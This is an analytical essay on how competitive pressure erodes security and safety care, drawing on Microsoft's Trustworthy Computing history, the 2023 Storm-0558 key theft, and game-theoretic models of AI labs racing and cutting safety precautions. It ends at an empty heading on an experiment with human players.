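Even customers who care about their own security have trouble buying it, because they cannot tell good security from bad. Anderson explained this with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 200 used cars for sale. Half are good and worth $3,000 each, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers will pay up to $2,000 for a car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which leaves only lemons on the market, and once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000. No good cars are sold, even though some buyers would have paid $3,000 for one.

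A company that spends an extra year securing its program reaches the market a year later and struggles to charge more, because buyers cannot easily tell that the program is more secure. When the market for antivirus software took off in the 1990s, people bought the $10 product over the $20 one.

The usual remedy is for an expert to inspect the product. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government evaluated the systems it was going to rely on. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, vendors chose and paid the evaluator, so they could choose the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in every one. Disputed cases are bound to look worse than average, but the incentive he identified doesn't depend on them.

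### One attacker against an army

Anderson also argued that even a defender with enormous resources can't keep attackers out by fixing flaws after release. He imagined a large program, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for bugs. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him ten million hours a year.

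With a million bugs to find, one turns up about every 1,000 hours (a billion divided by a million), so Paddy finds one in a year. In ten million hours, Brian finds 10,000, which is 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1%. Anderson mistakenly gave these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%.

The correction strengthens Anderson's conclusion. He thought Brian would find Paddy's bug within ten years, but at the rates he gave, Brian has only about a 10% chance of finding it by then, and Paddy will have found nine more. Brian would need almost 70 years to have an even chance of finding one particular bug.

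Anderson considered some ways around this problem. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need 100 helpers, but together they would still do only a hundredth of Brian's testing. A better compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) might remove thousands of similar bugs at once, such as the kind that let the Morris worm in through Finger. The company could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly, but that would make applications harder to write, and the company needs to keep developers happy.

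The same arithmetic shows another way out. Suppose testing becomes so much cheaper that each side does 100 or 1,000 times as much in a year, and that Brian fixes everything he finds.

| Testing by each side | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of these that Brian misses | Bugs only Paddy knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1 | 99% | 1 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 0.005% | fewer than 0.1 |

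Cheaper testing helps Paddy, the attacker, at first, but beyond a certain point Brian, the defender, finds practically every bug. The attacker therefore has the advantage only while a program has far more bugs than even the defender can find.

The table makes Brian's position look better than it would be, because finding a bug doesn't fix it. Microsoft has to act on his reports, which Anderson joked it would stop reading, and users have to install the patches. The example also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. There is some evidence that real software can run short of bugs. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that the rate of new vulnerability reports for the core of OpenBSD, an operating system, fell over six years. Anderson later wrote that software can improve with age, like wine. However, OpenBSD's developers care unusually about security, and a company that keeps adding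 features in a hurry also keeps adding bugs.

### Flaws that governments keep

Many intelligence agencies attack as well as defend. Anderson asked what the head of an American agency would do on learning of a new flaw in Windows 2000. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans. Keeping quiet would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would get credit for its successes abroad, while its superiors would probably never hear about foreigners who used the same flaw against Americans. The temptation to keep quiet is greater in a small country, which has fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to spy on.

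Like export controls on encryption, this is a way rivalry between states can weaken everyone's security even when no one is rushing. A company in a race may leave a flaw in its product because looking for it takes time. In this case someone has already found the flaw, but the public stays exposed because another country's citizens use the same software.

Anderson's passage is a thought experiment and does not show how often agencies behave this way. Tyler Moore, Allan Friedman and Ariel Procaccia later modelled an agency with both jobs and concluded that it would stockpile flaws if it could ignore the costs to others. A government can, however, make its agencies count those costs. Anderson also describes an American compromise in which people reported flaws to the emergency centre set up after the Morris worm, and the centre shared them with the NSA before the vendor had finished fixing them.

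### "Move fast and break things"

The best-known slogan for shipping early is Facebook's "Move fast and break things". Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, explained it in a letter to investors in Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012). He wrote that most companies slow down too much as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. Moving fast, he argued, lets a company build more and learn faster, and "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Facebook had a system that could try out thousands of versions of the site at a time, and "Done is better than perfect" was painted on its walls.

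The letter mostly justifies speed as a way to learn, with little about beating competitors. Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, emphasized competition more in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, warning that "the competition will be brave" and that customers look elsewhere whenever a company rests. Neither the letter nor Bosworth recommended weak security, and the filing that contains the letter describes a security team that searched for vulnerabilities and hired outside auditors. But the slogan accepted bugs in general, and some bugs let attackers in.

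Facebook dropped the slogan in April 2014. Ortutay (2014) reported in *As Facebook matures, it looks to grow mobile reach* that Zuckerberg replaced it at a developer conference with "Move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure. He said the old approach was no longer fast, because fixing the bugs took more time than tolerating them had saved.

He also valued stability because he wanted outside developers to build on Facebook, and they had complained that its updates broke their apps. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*, the company now promised to keep the functions they relied on stable for at least two years and to fix bugs within 48 hours. Microsoft had gone easy on security to court developers, and Facebook became more reliable for the same reason. Both gave developers what they wanted, since developers have to deal with an app that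 stops working, while a break-in mostly harms users.

Facebook changed because bugs had become expensive for it and its partners. It would not have had the same reason to fix a flaw that harmed only other people.

Zuckerberg later told the investor Reid Hoffman, on the podcast Masters of Scale (2018), that the strategy suits internet software "that you can change every day", a condition the slogan leaves out. Hoffman added that entrepreneurs have to tell "fixable" mistakes from "fatal" ones, and that mistakes in physical products cost much more to fix. If a new button confuses people, Facebook sees them stop using it and removes it the next morning. Months of checking in advance would be a waste for errors that do so little harm and are so easy to reverse.

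Security flaws often fail both parts of that test. The company may not learn of the flaw, since a thief who exploits it is unlikely to report it the way a confused user reports an error. Fixing the flaw also may not undo the harm, because a patch doesn't recover data that someone has already copied. Snopes' *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And Break Things’?* quotes an early remark of Zuckerberg's that it is more useful to make things happen and "apologize later" than to get every detail right first. That is poor advice when the company can apologize for the harm but not repair it.

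AI companies make some errors that they can fix after release and some that they cannot. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct a fault for every user within the day, much as Facebook could with its website. But it cannot correct a fault in a copy of the model's weights that someone has stolen or that the developer has published.

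## What made software companies take security seriously, and did it last?

Worms spread through Microsoft's products three times in the summer of 2001. In February 2002 the company stopped work on Windows to look for flaws, and it then rebuilt the way it developed software. In 2024 a US government board concluded that Microsoft had drifted back to its old priorities. Because Microsoft announced its change of policy on a known date, its record before and after can be roughly compared.

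### The worms of 2001

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye announced a flaw in Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's program for running websites. The Morris worm had exploited the same kind of error in Finger. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy traced what happened to the many machines whose owners did not install it.

The Code Red worm appeared on 12 July. Each copy picked its targets with a random-number generator, but every generator started from the same value, so all the copies attacked the same machines in the same order and the worm spread slowly. On 19 July a version without this mistake infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Most belonged to homes and small businesses. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that Code Red and its successors cost more than $2.6 billion.

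Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, followed in August and left a back door on each machine it infected. Nimda, which appeared in September, searched for those back doors. It also spread through email, infected websites and shared folders, according to CERT/CC (2001), the emergency centre founded after the Morris worm. On some computers, previewing the email was enough to run the worm.

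Customers were losing patience. The analyst firm Gartner advised companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to look for alternatives to IIS immediately. Its reasons were mostly financial, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001), because patches for IIS arrived "almost weekly" and installing them made it more expensive to own. The Register's *Ditch Microsoft IIS now, says Gartner* (2001) reports that Gartner also told customers to hold off on any products from .NET, Microsoft's new software platform, that relied on IIS.

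The worms had made poor security visible to buyers, since anyone could count patches and infected machines. Customers also had an alternative to Microsoft's web server, IIS. Although Microsoft dominated the PC, they could switch to Apache, a free web server that was already a serious competitor.

### Ten weeks without new features

In December 2001 Michael Howard, a Microsoft engineer, spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, the company's chairman, and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read the book and loved it.

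On 15 January 2002 Gates wrote to every Microsoft employee that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". His reasons were commercial. New features "won't matter unless customers trust our software", and without trust people would not adopt .NET. The Register, which printed the memo in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), suspected a publicity exercise.

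Others had doubts too. An analyst in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) was surprised that Microsoft was only now hearing complaints its users had been making loudly for a long time. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out that a Microsoft vice president had said in November that Windows XP had no buffer overflows left, the kind of error behind Code Red. Researchers then found one in a feature that most people did not need and Microsoft had switched on by default.

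But Microsoft did follow through. Steve Lipner, who directed its security assurance, told CODE Magazine that about four people trained 8,500 colleagues in the last week of January by filling a 950-seat room ten times. From 1 February, everyone working on Windows stopped their usual work to look for security problems. Microsoft (2003) says more than 11,000 Windows engineers stopped for ten weeks, while *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) says the halt lasted two months. Gates put the cost at over $100 million, according to *What security push?*, a 2007 critique from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University.

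Windows Server 2003, which was already in testing, was the first product to benefit. Microsoft redesigned IIS and turned it off by default, because many customers had not realised they were running it. In all, it disabled or restricted more than 20 services.

Before the halt, Microsoft usually turned a feature on by default if there was any chance a customer would want it. That habit explains much of the damage from Code Red. Microsoft was competing on features and convenience, so the insecure setting would have been attractive even without a deadline.

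### Slammer and the limits of patching

A company that ships first and patches later relies on customers to install the patches. On 25 January 2003, a year after the memo, the Slammer worm showed how badly that approach could fail. It used a flaw in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, for which a patch had been available since the previous July.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. The traffic disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre. Many network operators blocked the worm within the hour, but by then it had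 reached nearly every machine it could infect.

Customers had about three weeks to install the patch for Code Red before its main outbreak, and about six months to install the one for Slammer. The extra time did not solve the problem, and even Microsoft left some of its own servers unpatched. A spokesman said in InformationWeek's *Microsoft Was Vulnerable To Worm 2* (2003) that administrators "didn't get around to it when they should have". In the same article, Schneier said that administrators faced several patches a week, and that SQL Server patches were difficult to install and could break the program. Microsoft moved to a monthly patch schedule in October 2003.

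Cherry (2003) argued in *Slammer Worm* that Code Red had forced Microsoft's Windows group to reconsider its methods, and that Slammer was now forcing the SQL Server group to do the same. In his view, customers had reason to worry that each part of Microsoft would need its own crisis before it changed.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft made its new methods permanent in January 2004 as the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe six stages:

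1. Requirements. The team building a product gets an adviser, or "security buddy", from a central security team, and plans its security goals along with its features.
2. Design. The team lists every part of the program that an outsider can reach and tries to shorten the list. It also does threat modelling, which means working out what an attacker might want, how they could get at it, and what would stop them.
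3. Implementation. Programmers avoid risky ways of writing code. Tools scan the code for known kinds of error, other tools bombard the program with malformed input to see if it breaks (called fuzzing), and trained colleagues read the code.
4. Verification. Once the program works, the whole team spends a period searching for flaws, including in old code that nobody has touched for years.
5. Release. Two to six months before the product is finished, the central team carries out a Final Security Review. If it finds a pattern of flaws, the developers are supposed to go back and fix the cause.
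6. Support. After release, the company investigates each reported flaw and changes its tools or training to prevent similar ones.

Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered threat modelling the most valuable part, and during the 2002 halt it had uncovered half of all the bugs found. They saw much less value in hiring people to attack a finished product. If such a test finds many flaws, the earlier stages have failed, and fixing only those flaws leaves the rest in place.

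The Final Security Review is the part of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) most relevant to haste. People outside the product team conduct it, so a team that is running late can't quietly skip it. The SDL became mandatory for almost any product that connected to a network or handled personal data. Lipner and Howard give a game for very young children as an example of an exempt product.

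### Did it work?

Microsoft counted 40 security bulletins rated "critical" or "important" for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on sale, and nine for Windows Server 2003 over the same length of time, 78% fewer. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives broader counts of 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for its successor. Microsoft's total across all products fell less steeply, from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004. Perhaps most impressively, the new version of IIS, which was off by default, needed one bulletin in two years.

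These counts have several weaknesses. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and according to the CERIAS critique, bundling patches together hid how many flaws there were. Bulletins also record only the flaws that someone found and reported, so a new product with few users may look safer than it is. There was also no control group, so other changes in those years, such as better testing tools, might have improved security anyway. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it "premature" to make conclusive claims.

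Even so, bundling alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 40 to nine. Part of the fall probably came from switching services off rather than from better code, but customers were safer either way.

The improvement had limits. By 2007 Microsoft's new Windows Vista had a flaw very similar to one the company had known about for years, which CERIAS took as a sign that managers had treated security as a temporary campaign. A Microsoft employee replied that the training had continued. Dark Reading's *Has Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing Got Us Anywhere?* describes another flaw, which Microsoft patched in 2008. Nobody had taught the developers about that type of error, and the fuzzing tools had no test for it.

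It is less clear whether the halt paid for itself. The CERIAS critique cites a Microsoft employee's unconfirmed estimate that responding to one major flaw often cost the company close to $1 million. If the estimate is right, 31 fewer serious bulletins saved about $31 million in 320 days. At that rate, Windows Server alone would have taken nearly three years to recover the halt's $100 million cost. The rest of the return had to come from other products and from customers who stayed. The estimated cost of Code Red and its successors was 26 times that of the halt, but it fell mostly on other people. If Microsoft had been liable for even a small part of it, the halt would clearly have been worth the money much earlier.

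### The stolen key

In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government and private experts, explains how the group got in.

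When someone logs in to an online service, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies them. The system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature instead of requiring the password again. Anyone with the key can therefore forge tokens for other people's accounts. Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked on government mailboxes, but Microsoft had published its consumer and business keys in one shared list, at customers' request, and had not properly updated the software meant to tell them apart.

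The key should also have been retired by then. Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for its business accounts but still did it by hand for consumer ones. In 2021 a manual replacement contributed to a major outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic warning for old keys.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had written its own alert using a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key and could not confirm any of them. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024.

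The Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a corporate culture that "deprioritized" security investment and risk management. It quoted Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". It also recommended that Microsoft consider giving new cloud features lower priority until security had improved substantially, roughly what Gates had ordered 22 years earlier.

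A race seems to explain only part of the neglect. The Board warned against letting "go-to-market factors" undermine security, and its advice on features implies that building them took engineers away from security work. But the recorded reason for the most damaging decision was fear of another outage, and charging for logs was a way to make money, not to save time.

Microsoft's competitors are further evidence that competition alone doesn't explain the neglect of security, because they sold cloud services in the same market, under much the same pressure to add features, and made different choices. In 2009 hackers whom researchers connect to Storm-0558 broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google then rebuilt its identity system. It now records many of the tokens it issues, so that a forged one has no matching record, and replaces keys automatically where it can. Amazon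 and Oracle also had defences that Microsoft lacked. However, the Board's descriptions of these defences came from the companies themselves, which had an interest in looking good.

The SDL probably did little to prevent this kind of failure. Lipner and Howard designed it for products that a team finishes and ships, with a review before release. An online service is never finished, and replacing an old key is part of running the service rather than writing it. Cherry's worry that each product group would need its own crisis turned out to be about right.

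### The second reform

Microsoft announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, before the Board finished its work. The company cooperated fully with the Board, although it maintained at first that the errors in its published explanation were "not material". Microsoft's tone changed after the report appeared in April 2024. In May the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of its top executives' pay to security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, told the House Homeland Security Committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every failing the Board listed.

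In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote that he had seen significant effort to repair old systems. The results since then are mixed. In July 2025 attackers, who Microsoft said included Chinese state groups, broke into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The patches Microsoft had issued earlier that month were incomplete. daily.dev's *25 Years of the Microsoft SDL* (2026), a summary of a talk by Howard, reports that AI agents had cut the time needed to resolve security problems from 5.9 months to 1.6. This is Microsoft's own figure, and it does not show whether its software has fewer security problems.

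Not everyone accepts that Microsoft was unusually careless. In *From Windows 9x to 11*, a 2023 Help Net Security interview, the Windows security expert Alex Ionescu said it was hard to name a company that had done better under the same constraints. He thought that Microsoft was serving its shareholders, as companies do, and that a society that wants something else has to use laws and fines.

### What moved the company

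Every one of these reforms, including Google's, followed public failures. The failures led to quick changes in the part of the company that had suffered them, but to much less change in its other parts.

Customers mattered most in 2001 and 2002, when they could see the damage and Gartner was telling them to switch to other products. By 2023 switching had become harder, since many organisations ran their email, documents and logins through Microsoft. Government played almost no part in the first reform but supplied the pressure for the second through the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could embarrass Microsoft but not fine it. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

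Microsoft could halt development in 2002 because it dominated the PC market, and few Windows users were going to switch in ten weeks. But that dominance also let the company neglect security for years without losing many customers.

An AI company in a close race would have less of this protection. Ten weeks is about a third of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average, and the leading American companies are probably less than seven months apart. An AI company's customers could leave more easily than Microsoft's, which might push it to fix a product that attackers keep hijacking in public. But customers would put much less pressure on it to guard its model weights, because a theft of weights doesn't crash their computers or empty their mailboxes, and they may never hear of it.

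## What do models and experiments say about races and cut corners?

Microsoft had no close competitor when it stopped work on Windows in 2002. Researchers have built mathematical models of what happens when there is a close competitor, and a recent experiment put people in that position. The models leave out most of what happens in a real company, but they show what must be true for a race to reward carelessness. Nearly all of them are about safety, with an AI disaster as the harm rather than a break-in, so only some of their conclusions apply to security.

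### A simple model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that much later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
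3. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

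Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth just under s − Δ to the second team, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, so the second team gains by overtaking only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader's best choice is therefore Δ/e, the highest safety level that does not tempt the rival to overtake. If its lead is at least e, the leader can choose complete safety.

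If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.4, it chooses 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

Suppose the leader with the small lead tried to be more careful, with a safety of 0.6. The rival could win with a safety just under 0.5, which would be worth almost 0.5 to it, whereas losing would be worth only 0.3. So the rival cuts its precautions, the leader cuts its own to get back in front, and they carry on until the leader's safety is 0.2 and the rival's is 0.1. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts precautions because the others might, until all have fewer than they would choose together. Both teams end up worse off, getting 0.2 and 0.1 on average. If both had kept complete safety, the leader would still have won and they would have got 1 and 0.5.

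### More rivals and more knowledge

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous by making it closer. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), where μ is the whole range, so the gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

The effect of knowledge is more surprising. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

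| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know how capable it or its rivals are cannot tell whether cutting precautions would change the result. If it was going to win anyway, the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, since it will probably be beaten unless it takes risks. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong team takes risks if it can see a rival close behind.

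These results have exceptions. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of up to 1, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, but 42% if they know each other's. The chance falls because a team with a comfortable lead can see that it is safe to be careful. More teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

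Much also depends on μ, which determines how often skimping on safety changes the winner. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes the winner, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, it nearly always does. Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research toward approaches to AI in which developers gain little by taking risks.

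### When the players are states

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues the team with the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck and applied the model to two states competing for a dangerous military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores (capability minus safety), the first state wins with probability

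exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 1, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning, so a state gains little by cutting precautions to get that far ahead. When m is 50, the same lead gives it a 99% chance.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Two states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and harder if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publicly known capabilities are more dangerous than secret ones only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plotted, the switch comes when m, the measure of decisiveness, is 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

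They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology refines an existing one, because developers then know how to turn effort into results. This seems to describe frontier models fairly well, as most build on the previous generation. If so, publishing how close the competitors are may do more harm than good, although nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can also cause haste. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 and found that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so the case doesn't test the model. It is also better evidence of fast building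 than of skipped precautions.

They also considered what happens if the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, for example because both states test dangerous prototypes. Each state then takes fewer precautions, since its own care protects it less.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is far behind the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile state that is not far behind will cut corners for a chance of winning. A leader therefore can't assume that a larger lead makes the race safer, because a hostile rival may be more careful once it has caught up than while it is still behind.

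### What lets rivals hold back

Pharmaceutical companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made failures expensive for the company responsible. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, and listed five conditions that make it easier for developers to be careful together:

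- **High trust.** Each developer expects the others to be careful too.
- **Shared upside.** Everyone gains a lot if all are careful.
- **Low exposure.** A developer that is careful while others are not loses little.
- **Low advantage.** A developer that is careless while others are careful gains little.
- **Shared downside.** Everyone loses a lot if all are careless.

In the example with a lead of 0.1, the teams share a large upside and a large downside, but either can lose first place if it alone is careful. They still race to the bottom, so a common interest in avoiding disaster is not enough to prevent it.

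All three authors worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that companies could solve the problem among themselves. But their conditions are useful whoever enforces the precautions. The authors also point out that companies can agree on a minimum level of care while competing on everything else.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, looked at reducing the advantage of winning by having companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If companies pledge half, and value money spent on the chosen causes at 60% of money they keep, an enmity of 0.8 falls in effect to 0.5, because losers share some of the benefit. A leader with a lead of 0.4 can then raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. Trust is again the difficulty, since a company that wins these profits may be powerful enough to break its promise.

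*The IAEA Solution*, whose title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a different bargain that states could make. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Under some conditions neither side gains by breaking the pact, so it needs no outside enforcer.

In a series of papers beginning in 2019, The Anh Han and colleagues dropped the assumption that developers calculate their best move. In their evolutionary models, companies copy whichever competitors are doing well, so a careless strategy spreads if it succeeds. Bova and colleagues summarise the result by saying that, unless policy gives companies an incentive to follow safety norms, they often ignore them in the hope of beating their rivals.

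### Two firms that can watch each other

Real developers can change their speed when they see what a rival is doing, which gives them another reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, at any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger unless either firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, in which case a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time.

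The firms can race at top speed, or they can pace, meaning they advance only as fast as safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its capability rises, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. If both firms race instead of pacing, each advances faster by 1 − g, so its profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). But if the rival will race regardless, a firm that paces gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α.

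Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the actual, changing rate does. When α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two amounts are 0.5 and 1:

- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. The danger is too small to outweigh the extra profits, and any agreement to pace would break down.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing can both last. Each firm paces if it expects the other to respond by pacing, and races if it expects the other to race regardless. Both would earn more by pacing.
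- Above 1, pacing can last but racing cannot, because even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

Competition therefore does not always end in a race to the bottom, even if companies care only about profit and no law restrains them. Companies are more careful when the danger is greater. They are also more careful when safety research moves faster, because they can then keep pace with it while giving up less growth. But a company that has already gone far beyond what safety research can handle may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much.

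Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. If a firm reveals a new system only at deployment, it can race in private and build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay between building a system and deploying it is short enough.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so each can punish a rival that speeds up, and a rival that knows it would be caught has a reason not to. Quick detection of a broken agreement is therefore more clearly useful than a public ranking of who is ahead.

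Even quick detection can backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop development for good but can't slow down. If each firm learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, neither may ever want to stop first, in which case disaster eventually becomes certain. The same happens if each firm is fairly sure that the other is a fanatic that will never stop. With a moderate amount of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping at once becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

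Fudenberg and Koh think their models might also apply to the United States and China. That would require both governments to see the same danger and to expect to suffer from it.

### How much of the haste comes from the contest?

A company may hurry for reasons other than beating its rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the reasons for hurrying for three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate AI engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but delays the reward.

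Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. The danger is a cumulative hazard, in which a reduction of 1% is roughly a one-point fall in the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3%, which has three parts:

- **Discounting, 0.25%.** A reward that arrives a month later is worth slightly less, so even labs that acted together would require this much.
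- **Externality, 0.50%.** A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each counts only its own third of the loss. Delay must therefore reduce the danger three times as much before a lab accepts it, which brings the total to 0.75%.
- **Contest, 7.5%.** A lab that arrives sooner has a better chance of winning the commercial prize at its rivals' expense.

Gan then removed the externality and the contest in turn. The third column gives the resulting chance of catastrophe:

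| Reasons to hurry, besides discounting | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | about 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (one rule for all labs) | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of that reduction. The average is 65%, but no single figure for the contest's share of the danger is correct, because the two causes reinforce each other.

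The figures are also limited by Gan's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest in the model to produce that result. The 7.5% is therefore what the other two causes could not explain, not a measurement of how competitive real labs are. The 75% chance of catastrophe is another assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a 25% chance instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

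Two of Gan's other results depend less on the exact split. If only one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three did. Better safety work also loses some of its benefit because labs speed up when speed is less dangerous. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs increased their research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. The same could happen with security if companies that trust their defences release products faster.

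### An experiment with human players

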